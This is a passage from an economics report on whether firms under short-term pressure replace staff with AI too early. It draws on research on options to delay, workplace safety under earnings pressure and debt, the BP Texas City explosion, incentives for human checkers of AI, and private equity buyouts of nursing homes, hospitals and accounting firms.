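A firm can also try AI on a small scale before it commits itself. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, compares three choices in a model with two periods:

value of deploying now = surplus this period − setup cost + discounted surplus next period

value of waiting = discounted average of (surplus next period − setup cost), counted as zero whenever it is negative

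value of a pilot = the same as waiting, but with a firm that has learned to use AI better − cost of the pilot

The surplus depends on how good AI is and how well the firm can use it. A firm that deploys AI now builds its processes around the current version, so it cannot benefit fully from later improvements. A firm that waits or runs a pilot gets the full improvement and can still decide against AI if the improvement is disappointing. More uncertainty about future AI therefore makes waiting and piloting more attractive, while the value of deploying now depends only on the average improvement.

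The values below are in arbitrary units and are not estimates of real returns. They use Tewari's illustrative settings, in which today's AI has a quality of 1.

| Expected quality of AI next period | Deploy, capturing 20% of the improvement | Deploy, capturing 80% | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | −0.10 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 2.4 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.16 |

Faster progress makes every option more valuable, but it increases the pilot's value most. For a firm that captures only 20% of the improvement, the pilot's advantage over immediate deployment grows from 0.22 to 0.71. Waiting without a pilot also gains slightly more than immediate deployment does. Rapid progress can therefore be a reason to delay, because a firm that buys today's AI does not automatically get tomorrow's. A firm that can easily replace one AI model with another captures more of the improvement and has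 less reason to wait.

The case for pilots depends partly on the assumption, in these settings, that the firm learns twice as much from a pilot as from full deployment. Tewari acknowledges that it may learn more from deployment. If it learned as much from deployment as from the pilot, deployment with 20% capture would be worth 0.12 at the slower rate of progress, slightly more than the pilot. At the faster rate, deployment would be worth 0.26 and the pilot 0.73. Faster progress alone would then switch the best choice from deploying to piloting, which makes the main result clearer.

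Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI and business software, and he discloses that he may hold investments affected by the subject he writes about. His advice to delay does not obviously serve that interest, though his advice to choose flexible systems might help some suppliers. The greater limitation is that his model covers the cost of installing AI but leaves out the staff it replaces. Rapid progress can also favor replacing staff early, because better AI may later make up for the loss if a firm dismissed people too soon.

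The insurer could apply the same approach to its staff by keeping ten of the 40 assessors for a year, which would save $3 million instead of $4 million. If those ten could catch the worst errors and train new colleagues, so that failure cost $6 million instead of $25 million, the plan would be worth $17.4 million today, more than either dismissing or keeping everyone. If failure would still cost more than $8.1 million, the insurer should keep all 40. A manager who counts only this year would dismiss everyone, because that saves $1 million more than keeping ten.

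### When waiting is the mistake

A decision that is hard to reverse can still be worth making now if the firm would lose more by waiting. In Pindyck's example, a market has room for only one firm, and a company that delays may lose its place to a competitor. The insurer should dismiss its team now if it would lose more than $5.3 million in profits to rivals by waiting a year. Tewari adds that a late adopter may lose access to customers, data or scarce technical staff. Some of those losses are also hard to reverse, so a firm that waits to keep one option open may lose another.

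Waiting is also pointless if the firm learns nothing from it. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, distinguish information that arrives whether or not a project goes ahead from information a firm can get only by going ahead. An oil company may have to drill to find out how much oil there is, but scientists can study the environmental risks without drilling. If a firm can learn only by acting, the case for some action is stronger.

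AI involves both kinds of information. The insurer can test a system on past claims, but it has to let the system work alone somewhere to find out how it performs when nobody is there to catch its errors. Fisher and Hanemann stress that a firm also has to ask how much it must do to get the information. The insurer might need to give the system only one region's claims for six months, and could give that region's assessors other work during the trial so that they would still be available if it failed.

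There is some evidence that companies respond to uncertainty about AI by holding back. Tewari cites research by Gandhi and colleagues, who found that firms whose workforces were more exposed to generative AI cut their investment after a widely used AI assistant was released in late 2022. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to the value of waiting. However, postponing equipment purchases also saves cash immediately, so a manager focused on the short term might do the same. Keeping a team while the firm learns more about AI costs money now, so it is better evidence that the firm is patient.

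The theory also applies to hiring, which Pindyck notes can be partly irreversible because hiring, training and firing workers is expensive. A patient firm that does not know whether it will need junior assessors in five years may therefore have good reason to hire fewer now, especially where the law makes dismissal costly. But if an assessor takes five years to train, a firm that freezes hiring for three years and then finds that it needs people will not have its first new expert until year eight, and some of those who could have taught her may have retired by then.

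## What firms under earnings pressure do to safety, quality control and compliance

An insurer that keeps ten assessors to check its AI pays them every quarter, and if they do their job well, the only benefit is that errors don't reach customers. Safety officers, quality inspectors and compliance staff are in much the same position. Companies have employed such people for decades, so researchers and accident investigators have studied what happens to their work when money or time runs short.

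### Injuries near the earnings target

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, found that injury rates were about 12% higher at firms that exactly met or just beat analysts' forecasts than at other firms. The other firms included some that missed their forecasts and some that beat them comfortably, so poor performance alone does not explain the gap. Caskey and Ozel matched injury records from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, to company earnings from 2002 to 2011. The matched data contained 35,350 yearly observations of workplaces at 868 firms, according to their article on the study, reposted by Metroforensics (2017).

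Among firms that narrowly met their earnings targets, injuries were higher where discretionary spending had fallen, which suggests cuts to training and supervision. They were also higher where employees produced more, which suggests longer hours and skipped precautions. The gap in injuries between firms that narrowly met their targets and other firms was smaller in highly unionized industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in workers' compensation, and among firms with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk.

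In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), Caskey and Ozel suggest that managers and employees overlook safety because the earnings target is close and an injury seems unlikely. If so, the target leads them to neglect safety, partly by misjudging the risk. Their comparison has the same weakness as Terry's, because firms can often choose to report earnings just above a forecast.

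*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at firms with more analyst coverage, especially where internal governance was weak or few workers belonged to unions. Managers of firms with more coverage were also more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. Analysts may therefore discourage neglect of safety in general but still provoke it when a firm is about to miss their earnings forecast by a cent. They can ask about injuries because employers have to record them. To monitor firms' oversight of AI in the same way, they would need a similar count of AI errors.

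### What a shortage of cash does

A firm may also cut back on safety because it lacks the money, even if its owners take a long-term view. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied injuries at 2,251 US firms from 2002 to 2009. When a firm's debt was higher by one standard deviation (about 22% of its assets), its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year. This difference is larger than the effects earlier research had found for OSHA inspections that end in a penalty. The link lasted at least two years. Injuries did not predict later debt, so the cost of injuries probably had not driven firms to borrow.

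Debt might still go together with something else that causes injuries, such as heavy machinery, which is dangerous and also makes good collateral. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed how much cash firms had:

- In 2004, a temporary tax cut let US companies bring foreign profits home cheaply. Injuries fell at firms that had such profits.
- In 2007 and 2008, credit markets froze. Injuries rose at firms with a lot of debt due.
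- During the 2000s, rising oil prices gave oil producers more cash. Injuries fell at their workplaces outside the oil business.

In each case, one standard deviation more cash flow is estimated to reduce injuries by 8% to 12%. The credit freeze is the weakest test, because injury trends at the two groups of firms differed before it began, and the oil test covers only 19 oil-producing firms. But few other explanations would fit all three events.

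Owners appear to bear part of the cost of injuries. A firm's value was 6.1% lower when its injury rate was one standard deviation higher. Cohn and Wardlaw convert this, very roughly, to $99,000 per injury in lost work, insurance and the higher pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. At the average rate, a firm with 1,000 employees would have about 41 injuries a year, and a 5.6% increase would add about 2.3. Cutting safety would then benefit owners only if it saved more than about $230,000 a year. However, badly run firms may have both more injuries and lower value.

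Customers can suffer too. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) found that firms with more debt were more likely to recall products and had more frequent and more severe recalls. Firms with more debt due at the start of the financial crisis also had more recalls. *Debt enforcement, financial leverage, and product failures* compared the United States with China and found that the relationship reverses where creditors have little power to collect, because indebted firms there can keep investing. Pressure from lenders therefore seems to matter more than debt itself. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) supports this, finding that safety worsened after firms broke the terms of their loans and creditors gained more control over them. However, injuries have fallen after some private equity buyouts,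 even though these add a lot of debt to firms.

Compliance can also weaken when business is good. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that when world metal prices rose, US metal mines had more injuries and broke more safety rules. When only a mine's cash flow rose, injuries fell. The likely reason is that an hour spent on safety instead of digging loses more sales revenue when prices are high. An insurer with a surge of new claims has a similar reason to let its assessors approve the AI's decisions with little scrutiny, whether or not it is focused on the short term.

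### The Texas City refinery

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a unit after maintenance. For more than three hours, they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out. The level indicator showed the liquid falling, and a backup alarm failed. The tower overflowed, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the vapor exploded. The blast killed 15 contract workers in and around nearby temporary trailers and injured 180 people.

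The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) traces the causes of the accident back more than a decade.

| Year | Decision or warning | Years before the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–1999 | Maintenance spending falls by 41%, mostly under the previous owner, Amoco | 6 to 13 |
| 1997 | Amoco rebuilds the vent system without a flare, which would have burned off escaping vapor safely | 8 |
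| 1999 | BP takes over and orders cash costs cut by at least 25% | 6 |
| 2002 | An internal study warns of a possible major accident; engineers propose a flare, but BP chooses a cheaper option | 3 |
| 2003 | An audit finds equipment in poor condition and budgets too small for the known risks | 2 |
| 2004 | BP executives ask refineries for another 25% cut | Less than 1 |

The 1999 order was a company-wide cost target following a merger, not an attempt to meet one quarter's forecast. The head of one BP refinery thought it unsafe and refused to carry it out in full. Texas City cut its fixed costs by about 23% within a year, partly by cutting fire drills, inspection staff and training courses. The central training staff shrank from 28 to eight. Merritt (2007), the agency's chairman, said in *Testimony of Carolyn W. Merritt* that BP also removed one of the two control-room operators who watched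 the unit and a neighboring one, then gave the remaining operator a third unit in 2001. By the day of the explosion, the unit's operators had probably worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row.

Merritt's testimony to Congress gives the clearest evidence of short horizons. BP's Texas City refinery had nine managers from 1997 on, five of them between 2001 and 2003. She said they collected the rewards for meeting cost targets but "would be gone before the consequences". Safety counted for only 10% in managers' pay plans and was measured only by the rate of personal injuries, mostly from slips, falls and vehicle accidents. The refinery's rate was very low, which misled BP about the risk of an explosion. An insurer could make a similar mistake by judging its AI on average accuracy while rare, expensive errors became more likely.

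The Chemical Safety Board concluded that cost-cutting, failure to invest and pressure to produce had impaired safety at the refinery. BP disagreed, and a spokesman noted that the company's own investigation had not listed budget decisions among the root causes, EHS Today's *CSB* reported. Former secretary of state James Baker, who led an independent panel that examined BP's US refineries, said the panel "could not determine that BP ever purposely withheld resources" for safety, according to VOA News. But the panel did find that BP had not ensured enough resources for preventing major accidents, Izundu reported in the Oil & Gas Journal. The panel was not tasked with finding the causes of the explosion, so its view of BP's motives does not contradict the agency's conclusion about the effects of the cuts.

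No one can show that a bigger budget would have kept the tower from overflowing. The vent system's design dated from the 1950s, and 23 people had died at the refinery in the 30 years before the disaster. Spending rose between 2000 and 2004, but mostly on environmental projects and emergency repairs. Merritt said that following existing federal rules would probably have prevented the accident.

Even for BP's owners, the cuts were not obviously a bad bet in advance. Capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance fell by $33 million from 1998 to 1999. If the refinery had saved that much every year for six years and the owners had then borne the disaster's full $1.5 billion cost, the savings would be worth about $153 million and the loss $945 million, discounted at 8% a year. On those assumptions, the owners would gain on average if the cuts raised the chance of disaster by less than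 about 16 percentage points. A refinery manager who expected to stay little more than a year had little reason to estimate that chance, because a disaster would probably happen after they left.

### Why even a patient firm may stop checking

In Bastani and Cachon's model, vigilance costs more as AI becomes more reliable, regardless of anyone's time horizon. They call this problem the "contracting paradox".

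Suppose an insurer's AI gets a share p of claims wrong, and each uncaught error costs $5,000. An assessor can catch every error by checking claims properly, but she would want $2 per claim for the effort. The insurer cannot see whether she checks, so it pays her a bonus for every claim that turns out to be correct. She would earn the bonus most of the time even if she approved everything unread. Checking raises her chance of earning it only by p, so the bonus must be at least $2/p to get her to check.

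| Share of claims the AI gets wrong | Expected loss without a check, per claim | Bonus needed, per claim | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $500 | $20 | Pay for the check |
| 2% | $100 | $100 | Either |
| 1% | $50 | $200 | Drop the check |
| 0.1% | $5 | $2,000 | Drop the check |

In every row, the check prevents more than $2 of losses and is worth the effort. But when the AI's error rate is below 2%, the insurer saves money by dropping the check. It therefore pays less per claim with a motivated checker and an AI that is wrong 10% of the time ($20) than with no checker and an AI that is wrong 1% of the time ($50). Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists three responses open to a rational firm: delay or limit its use of advanced AI, accept the AI's occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

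The paradox does the most harm at intermediate levels of reliability. At an error rate of 0.1%, dropping the check wastes only $3 per claim. A short horizon makes the problem worse. If three quarters of an error's cost arrives after the manager has left, she counts only $1,250 of it and drops the check once the error rate falls below 4% instead of 2%.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that no bonus that depends only on whether the final work is correct can remove the problem. The required payment still grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer, though a better-designed bonus may slow the growth. They propose planting errors for the assessor to find. If the insurer secretly inserts a wrong decision into 2% of claims and pays her $100 for each one she catches, checking earns her an average of $2 per claim no matter how good the AI is. That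 is just enough to make checking worth her while, and she catches the real errors while looking for the planted ones.

The planted errors have to resemble the AI's real mistakes, and somebody must know the right answers in advance. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing past errors that people have corrected, but a firm can do this only if it once had people correcting them. Better incentives may also slow the work. In the experiment reported in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), bonuses that varied with the AI's confidence improved the joint results of people and AI, but participants completed fewer tasks and sometimes relied too little on the AI when it was better than they were. A manager under earnings pressure would notice the lower output before the better decisions.

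### When AI is the better inspector

Removing a human checker does not always weaken oversight, because people are often poor at inspection. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists in which an AI system working alone outperformed about three quarters of them. Radiologists who could use the AI did no better on average than those who could not. They gave its prediction too little weight and forgot that it was based largely on the same images they had already seen. AI can also help people notice more, as it did for inexperienced doctors in the 2026 Norwegian colonoscopy trial. Results in factories are less consistent, as Ford's return to human engineers shows.

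An executive who replaces tired inspectors with a good automatic system may be spending more on safety. Cohn and Wardlaw count automating dangerous tasks among the ways firms invest in safety. At Texas City, the operators were exhausted, and the tower had no automatic safety device that could have stopped the overfilling.

A firm can also automate the cases where the AI is confident and have people concentrate on the rest. In an online fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* found that this was the best policy, because people made less effort when the AI was confident. It would also ease the contracting paradox, since errors are more common among uncertain cases and a checker has more reason to look for them. But nobody would routinely see the AI's confident mistakes, so the insurer would still need skilled people to review a sample of the automated cases.

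The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) recommended that regulators require refineries and chemical companies to assess how downsizing and budget cuts would affect safety. A board of directors could ask for the same assessment before a department hands its checking to AI. A short-sighted manager would then have to write down the risk she was leaving to her successor, and a manager who had overlooked the risk might notice it.

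### How soon the harm appears and who bears it

Common injuries appear quickly when safety is neglected. Caskey and Ozel found more of them in periods when firms just met their forecasts, and Cohn and Wardlaw found more in the year after a firm's debt was high. A manager who neglects everyday safety will usually still be in her job when injuries rise. A manager who neglects oversight of AI should also still be in her job when the errors come to light, if they are frequent and customers complain about them.

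Disasters are different because their timing is a matter of luck. If a cut creates a 5% chance of disaster each year, a manager who leaves after three years has an 86% chance of leaving before one happens. Owners who hold the firm for 20 years have a 36% chance of avoiding one. The risk begins on the day of the cut, so a short horizon matters even when the harm does not build up slowly. A few years without a disaster is also weak evidence that the cut was safe. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which Baker led, warned that time without an accident can lead to complacency.

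Much of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision. The refinery explosion at Texas City killed only contract workers, and 43,000 people had to shelter indoors. BP later paid a $21 million fine, the largest in OSHA's history at the time. But over the 20 years before the explosion, in which ten people died at the refinery, its owners had paid only $77,860 in fines. An insurer whose AI wrongly refused claims would also leave most of the cost with its customers.

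## What private equity buyouts show about deep cost-cutting

Cohn and Wardlaw found that more debt was associated with more workplace injuries, and a private equity buyout usually adds a lot of debt. A fund buys a company largely with borrowed money and plans to sell it within several years. Like the Texas City refinery managers, the fund expects to leave before long, but it controls the whole company and usually has no quarterly earnings target. Researchers have followed thousands of these companies to find out what such owners cut and who is worse off as a result.

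### How a wage cut raises the sale price

*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) explains that a typical private equity fund has ten years to return its investors' money, so it keeps each company for three to seven years. The fund's managers earn most of their pay from a 20% share of the increase in a company's value between purchase and sale. The company, not the fund, owes the money borrowed to buy it.

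Buyers commonly price a company at a multiple of its yearly earnings before interest and tax. At a multiple of ten, every dollar cut from the yearly wage bill adds ten dollars to the price. Suppose a fund pays $200 million for a company that assesses claims for several insurers and earns $20 million a year. The fund puts in $80 million and borrows the other $120 million. It then replaces the assessors with AI, which saves $4 million a year, and sells the company after three years. As in the earlier example, errors will cost $7 million a year from year 4.

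| | Yearly earnings the buyer expects | Sale price | Left for the fund after repaying the debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fund keeps the assessors | $20m | $200m | $80m |
| It replaces them, and the buyer sees only the savings | $24m | $240m | $120m |
| It replaces them, and the buyer also foresees the errors | $17m | $170m | $50m |

If the buyer sees only the savings, a 20% rise in the company's price becomes a 50% gain for the fund, because the debt stays the same. The fund's managers would receive $8 million of that gain. If the buyer foresees the errors, the fund loses $30 million on the sale, more than the $12 million it saved in wages over the three years. Before discounting, the fund can expect to profit from replacing the assessors unless the buyer has at least a 74% chance of foreseeing the errors.

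A planned sale doesn't necessarily shorten an owner's horizon. A well-informed buyer bases its price on the earnings it expects long after the sale, so the fund has a reason to care about them. Such buyers are often other funds or companies in the same industry, and they can examine the books for weeks before they bid. But they would still have trouble finding out what knowledge the company lost when it dismissed its assessors.

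Economists have argued about this since the 1980s, and *Private Equity and Long-Run Investment* (Lerner, Sorensen and Strömberg, 2010) sets out both sides. Michael Jensen predicted in 1989 that buyouts would free managers from the stock market's demand for steadily growing quarterly profits and put them under active owners who watch them closely. Critics reply that funds pay themselves special dividends and sell some companies very soon after buying them, which helps the funds collect fees and raise money for their next fund.

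Debt also brings deadlines. At 9% interest, the claims company would owe $10.8 million a year, more than half of what it earned before the buyout. The owners can lose the company if it misses an interest payment, a more serious consequence than the lower share price that follows a missed earnings target.

Sometimes the fund does well even if the company fails. In 2007 the Carlyle Group bought the nursing home chain HCR ManorCare for about $6.3 billion, roughly three quarters of it borrowed. Four years later it sold the chain's real estate for $6.1 billion, almost as much as it had paid for the whole chain, and the homes had to start paying rent. According to a Washington Post investigation that Gupta and colleagues cite, care got worse after that sale. ManorCare could not pay its rent and interest, and it entered bankruptcy in 2018.

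### Jobs, injuries and patents

The largest study of how buyouts affect jobs is *The (Heterogeneous) Economic Effects of Private Equity Buyouts* (Davis, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2025). It uses US census records to compare about 3,600 companies that private equity funds bought between 1980 and 2011 with companies of similar age and size in the same industry. The table shows how the two groups differed two years after the buyouts.

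| What the fund bought | Jobs | Jobs, leaving out units bought or sold later | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A listed company | −11.9% | −10.6% | +28% (very uncertain) |
| An independent private company | +14.9% | +4.7% | +11% |
| A division of a larger company | No clear change | −5.3% | No clear change |
| A company from another fund | +10.6% | +6.6% | No clear change |

After buyouts, jobs fell at listed companies but grew at private ones, although about two thirds of that growth came from buying other businesses. A planned exit alone therefore doesn't seem to make owners cut deeply. Davis and colleagues suggest that listed companies had more waste to remove because their scattered shareholders find it hard to monitor managers, while private companies needed money to expand. Across all the buyouts, more than 80% of the estimated gain in revenue per worker came from faster revenue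 growth and the rest from job cuts.

That is fairly good evidence against the idea that funds mainly strip companies, but it is weaker evidence about the quality of judgment in those companies. Revenue per worker goes up whenever a company replaces people and keeps its customers, even if its decisions are getting worse. Davis and colleagues also had to exclude from the productivity figures any company that closed all its sites. And funds choose what they buy, so the matched companies may differ from the targets in ways the census doesn't record.

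Workplace injuries fell after buyouts, which is surprising given the debt. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) compares workplaces of listed US companies that private equity funds bought between 1997 and 2007 with similar workplaces. From the four years before the buyout to the four years after, injuries fell by 11% to 15% relative to the comparison group, or by seven to ten a year for every 1,000 employees. Companies were probably not just hiding injuries, because government inspectors also cited them for fewer violations.

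The decline was smaller where the buyout added more debt, in line with Cohn and Wardlaw's earlier work. It was larger at companies that had shown signs of earnings pressure before the buyout: accounting that made profits look better, coverage by many analysts, and large investors who traded often. Buyouts may therefore have improved safety partly by freeing managers from quarterly targets. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw emphasized this explanation in a 2018 draft of the paper, which reported no decline at companies that were already private. In the 2020 version, they call any such conclusion speculative because the same signs could reflect other differences between companies. Executives they interviewed did describe longer planning horizons and closer monitoring after buyouts.

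Research did not appear to suffer after buyouts either. Lerner and colleagues examined patents at 472 companies from three years before a buyout to five years after. The number of patents did not appear to change, but later inventors cited the post-buyout patents more often, and companies concentrated on the fields where they were already strong. The researchers could not rule out that funds picked companies whose research was about to improve.

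A fund that neglected safety or research would risk selling the company for less, because the next buyer can read the injury log and look up the patents. Institutional knowledge is harder for a buyer to check. Cohn and colleagues also found that job cuts were concentrated in workplaces with few injuries, which they think had too many back-office staff. AI now replaces human judgment in these kinds of jobs, and a buyer could not tell from injury rates or patents whether the people who left had known something important.

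### Nursing homes and hospitals

The most serious evidence of harm comes from nursing homes. Gupta and colleagues used the records of 4.2 million patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans, to study 1,674 US homes that private equity funds acquired in 128 deals. Deaths during the stay or within 90 days rose by only about 2% after the purchase, relative to other for-profit homes.

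But the homes had also begun to take healthier patients, which would hide a decline in care. To correct for this, the researchers used the fact that people tend to choose a nearby home. For each patient, they took the distance to the nearest home owned by a fund and subtracted the distance to the nearest other home. A patient whose figure was five miles lower was 2.6 percentage points more likely to enter a fund's home, an increase of about a fifth. Patients with high and low figures were almost identical in age, sex and health, so distance works somewhat like a lottery that sends similar people to different owners.

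With this method, going to a fund-owned home raised the risk of death by about two percentage points, or 11%. Gupta and colleagues estimate that this amounts to 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years. The 11% figure applies to patients who chose a home because it was close, though a further analysis found a similar average for Medicare patients in general. The method accounts for which patients entered a home, but not for which homes the funds bought. However, deaths were not already rising before the purchases. The result also held for large chains that stayed about the same size, so it was probably not a side effect of merging small homes.

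The risk of death rose by about 14% for healthier patients and about 8% for those in poor health, and changes in staffing may explain the difference. Nursing assistants, who help patients move, wash and use the toilet, worked 3% fewer hours per patient, while the homes hired more registered nurses, who handle the most medical parts of care. The homes seem to have protected the work that looked most critical and cut the routine attention that prevents infections and falls. An insurer could make the same mistake by keeping its specialists for large claims and removing the people who notice small irregularities.

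The evidence from hospitals is similar but less consistent. *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) compared 51 hospitals that funds had acquired with 259 similar ones, from three years before the purchase to three years after. Falls, infections and other harm to patients in the hospital rose by 25%, or 4.6 cases per 10,000 stays. Bloodstream infections from central lines, which are tubes placed in large veins, rose by 38% even though the hospitals placed 16% fewer of them. Deaths within 30 days of leaving the hospital did not change.

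A later study by Kannan, Song and others looked at emergency departments in hospitals bought by private equity. Deaths rose by seven per 10,000 visits, from a starting level of 52, according to Miller's *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity*. The hospitals had cut emergency department pay by 18% and their full-time staff by almost 12%. Song said that cutting staff in such departments often means "cutting the capacity to take care of people". Intensive care units made similar cuts without a significant change in deaths, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition*. Funds tended to choose financially healthy hospitals, so earlier financial trouble is unlikely to explain the harm.

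### When cuts harm the people a company serves

The studies suggest that deep cuts do more harm where the people receiving a service cannot judge its quality and somebody else pays for it. Government programs provide about 75% of an average nursing home's revenue, at a fixed daily rate that doesn't depend on quality. Since families also barely respond to published ratings, a home that cuts care loses little income.

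Gupta and colleagues tested part of this in their data and found that quality fell mainly at homes that got an above-median share of their revenue from Medicare. They also cite work by Ashvin Gandhi and co-authors, who found that buyouts increased nursing staff at homes facing strong competition and reduced it at other homes. Restaurants also fit the pattern. Diners pay for their own meals and can easily go elsewhere, and Cohn and colleagues cite research finding that restaurants' health ratings improved after buyouts.

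Other medical results do not fit this pattern. *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions* found that the 30-day death rate among heart attack patients fell by 1.4 percentage points after funds acquired hospitals, with no clear change for four other conditions. Dixit, Philips and colleagues (2026), in *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations*, found no meaningful change in hospital admissions after funds bought doctors' practices, and slightly fewer emergency visits. In both cases, Medicare pays and few patients can assess their own treatment. Perhaps hospitals look after heart attack patients because regulators use the death rate for heart attacks as a standard measure of quality. But Medicare's administrators also define and track the hospital-acquired harm that increased, so measurement can't fully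 explain the difference.

The amount of hands-on work a service requires may matter as much as who pays for it. Nursing homes and emergency departments mostly provide staff time, so cutting staff quickly reduces care. Too few industries have been studied to separate this explanation from the one about hidden quality.

The difficulty of observing quality cannot explain why funds cut more than other owners, since the other for-profit homes in the comparison had the same patients and the same payer. Every owner had the opportunity to cut quality unnoticed, but something about the buyout gave funds a stronger motive. Quality fell most at homes with large financial obligations, which suggests that debt was part of that motive. But fund ownership brings debt, a planned exit and stronger profit incentives together, and the studies do not isolate the effect of the planned exit.

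The nursing home deaths are mainly evidence of an externality rather than short-termism, because the harm fell on patients. The homes' reported profit did not change after the buyouts, while their interest payments more than tripled and their rent and fees to the funds rose. If Medicare pays the same for worse care, even an owner who planned to keep a home forever could gain from cutting care.

Several kinds of work that firms now give to AI have some of the same features.

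| Work | Who pays | Who suffers from a mistake | When the payer is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about an order | The customer | The same customer | Almost immediately |
| Preparing tax returns | The client | The same client | If the tax authority checks, perhaps years later |
| Managing rented homes | The landlord | Mostly the tenant | When tenants complain or leave |
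| Deciding claims under an employer's health plan | Largely the employer | The patient | Rarely |

Health claims most resemble the nursing homes, and a longer horizon would do little to protect patients there. Customer service resembles them least, because a firm that cuts too far finds out while the same managers are in charge, as Klarna did. Short-termism is more likely to matter for tax returns. A client who discovers an error three years later can take her business elsewhere, but by then the fund that replaced the accountants with AI may have sold the firm.

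### Buying service firms to automate them

Michael Cohn (2026), in *Accounting firm M&A on the rise*, reports that the number of mergers and acquisitions of accounting firms rose by 26% in 2025 and kept climbing in 2026, driven by private equity. Some firms have already changed owners again. Hagy (2026), in *Prosperity flips PE partners*, describes a firm in which the fund manager Lightyear Capital took a majority stake while the previous investor, Unity Partners, kept a minority.

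Some buyers acquire such firms to rebuild them around AI. Thrive Holdings buys accounting and IT firms outright and places its own AI engineers inside them. In 2026, it raised $2 billion from investors including SoftBank at a $12 billion valuation (Dina, 2026, *Thrive Holdings raises $2bn at a $12bn valuation*). PYMNTS's *Buy the Firm, Then Rebuild It With AI* (2026) reports that one of Thrive's companies, Current, has bought 48 local accounting firms. OpenAI owns part of Thrive Holdings and has helped it build a system that processes tax returns. An earlier version of the system handled 7,000 returns in a pilot at Crete, another group of accounting firms backed by Thrive, and cut preparation time by a third.

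In a different arrangement with private equity, the AI developer Anthropic launched a company called Ode with the investment firms Blackstone and H&F in July 2026 to help businesses deploy AI (Mergers & Acquisitions, *Anthropic, Blackstone and H&F Launch Ode*, 2026). Ode has since bought a consultancy (Hornstein, *Anthropic's Enterprise AI Venture Buys Consultancy*).

The London start-up Dwelly buys rental agencies and moves them onto a single AI platform. It says one property manager can now look after more than 300 homes, up from about 100. Dwelly manages over 15,000 properties, so at the new ratio it would need about 50 managers instead of 150. If each costs £40,000 a year, that saves £4 million, which would add £40 million to the company's price if it were valued at ten times earnings. Tenants would bear much of the harm if 50 managers proved too few.

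The results so far come from the companies themselves and concern speed and accuracy. Thrive's executives say their tax system enters data with up to 98% accuracy. At that rate, if errors strike at random, only 36% of returns with 50 entries would be free of mistakes before anyone checks them. Errors may cluster in fewer returns, and an accountant may catch most of them, but accuracy still depends heavily on the people who check. The companies have not shown how many experienced accountants they have kept, how many juniors they are training or how the finished returns fare when tax authorities examine them. Some of these outcomes could take years to appear. The nursing home study, for comparison, followed homes for an average of eight years after their purchase.

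The speed of the buying is a reason for caution. In Davis and colleagues' data, jobs grew less at companies bought by private equity groups that were rapidly increasing their number of deals, and productivity gains were larger for deals made when credit was tight. One explanation is that easy credit leads funds to buy weaker companies and spread the funds' experienced managers across too many deals. A group that buys dozens of accounting firms could likewise struggle to learn which of the firms' habits matter.

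PYMNTS describes the new AI-focused owners as seeking to keep client relationships rather than resell quickly. Conventional private equity firms also invest in accounting. *Inside a TPG-Backed Accounting Firm's Plans for AI and More Acquisitions*, published by The Information, reports that Smith + Howard, which is backed by the private equity company TPG, is preparing further acquisitions and exploring how AI could do its basic work. Researchers could eventually compare the two kinds of owner. If firms with a planned sale keep fewer people able to check the AI than firms with similar tools and clients but no planned sale, short horizons would be a likely reason. If both keep equally few, cheaper AI, competition or a shared misjudgment would explain it better.

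## Whether worker representation, job protection and patient owners change automation choices

If short horizons lead firms to replace too many people with AI, firms should replace fewer when somebody with a longer horizon has a say in the decision. A claims assessor who expects to stay at her insurer for another 20 years, or a family that plans to leave the company to its children, may look further ahead than the chief executive. Laws that make dismissal expensive add a cost that the firm has to pay while the manager is still in the job, but they don't change her horizon.

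### Workers on the board

Codetermination is employees' legal right to seats on the company board or to a say through works councils. In Germany, a supervisory board appoints and oversees a company's executives, and the law has given workers seats on some of these boards since 1951, according to Equitable Growth's *Labor in the Boardroom*. Employee directors might make a board more careful about replacing people because they often expect to stay longer than the executives. In Caosun and Aral's model, a worker with ten years ahead of her chooses less AI than a manager with three. Another reason is that employee directors may know things that don't appear in the accounts, for example that the same three assessors settle every dispute over the insurer's old policies.

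Economists' main objection concerns what they call hold-up. Once a company has paid for a machine that only its staff can run, the staff can threaten to stop work unless they get higher pay. Owners who expect this will buy fewer machines. Presidente (2022), in *Institutions, Holdup and Automation*, expresses the problem in a formula:

wage = β × (revenue − the part of the investment the firm could recover if work stopped)

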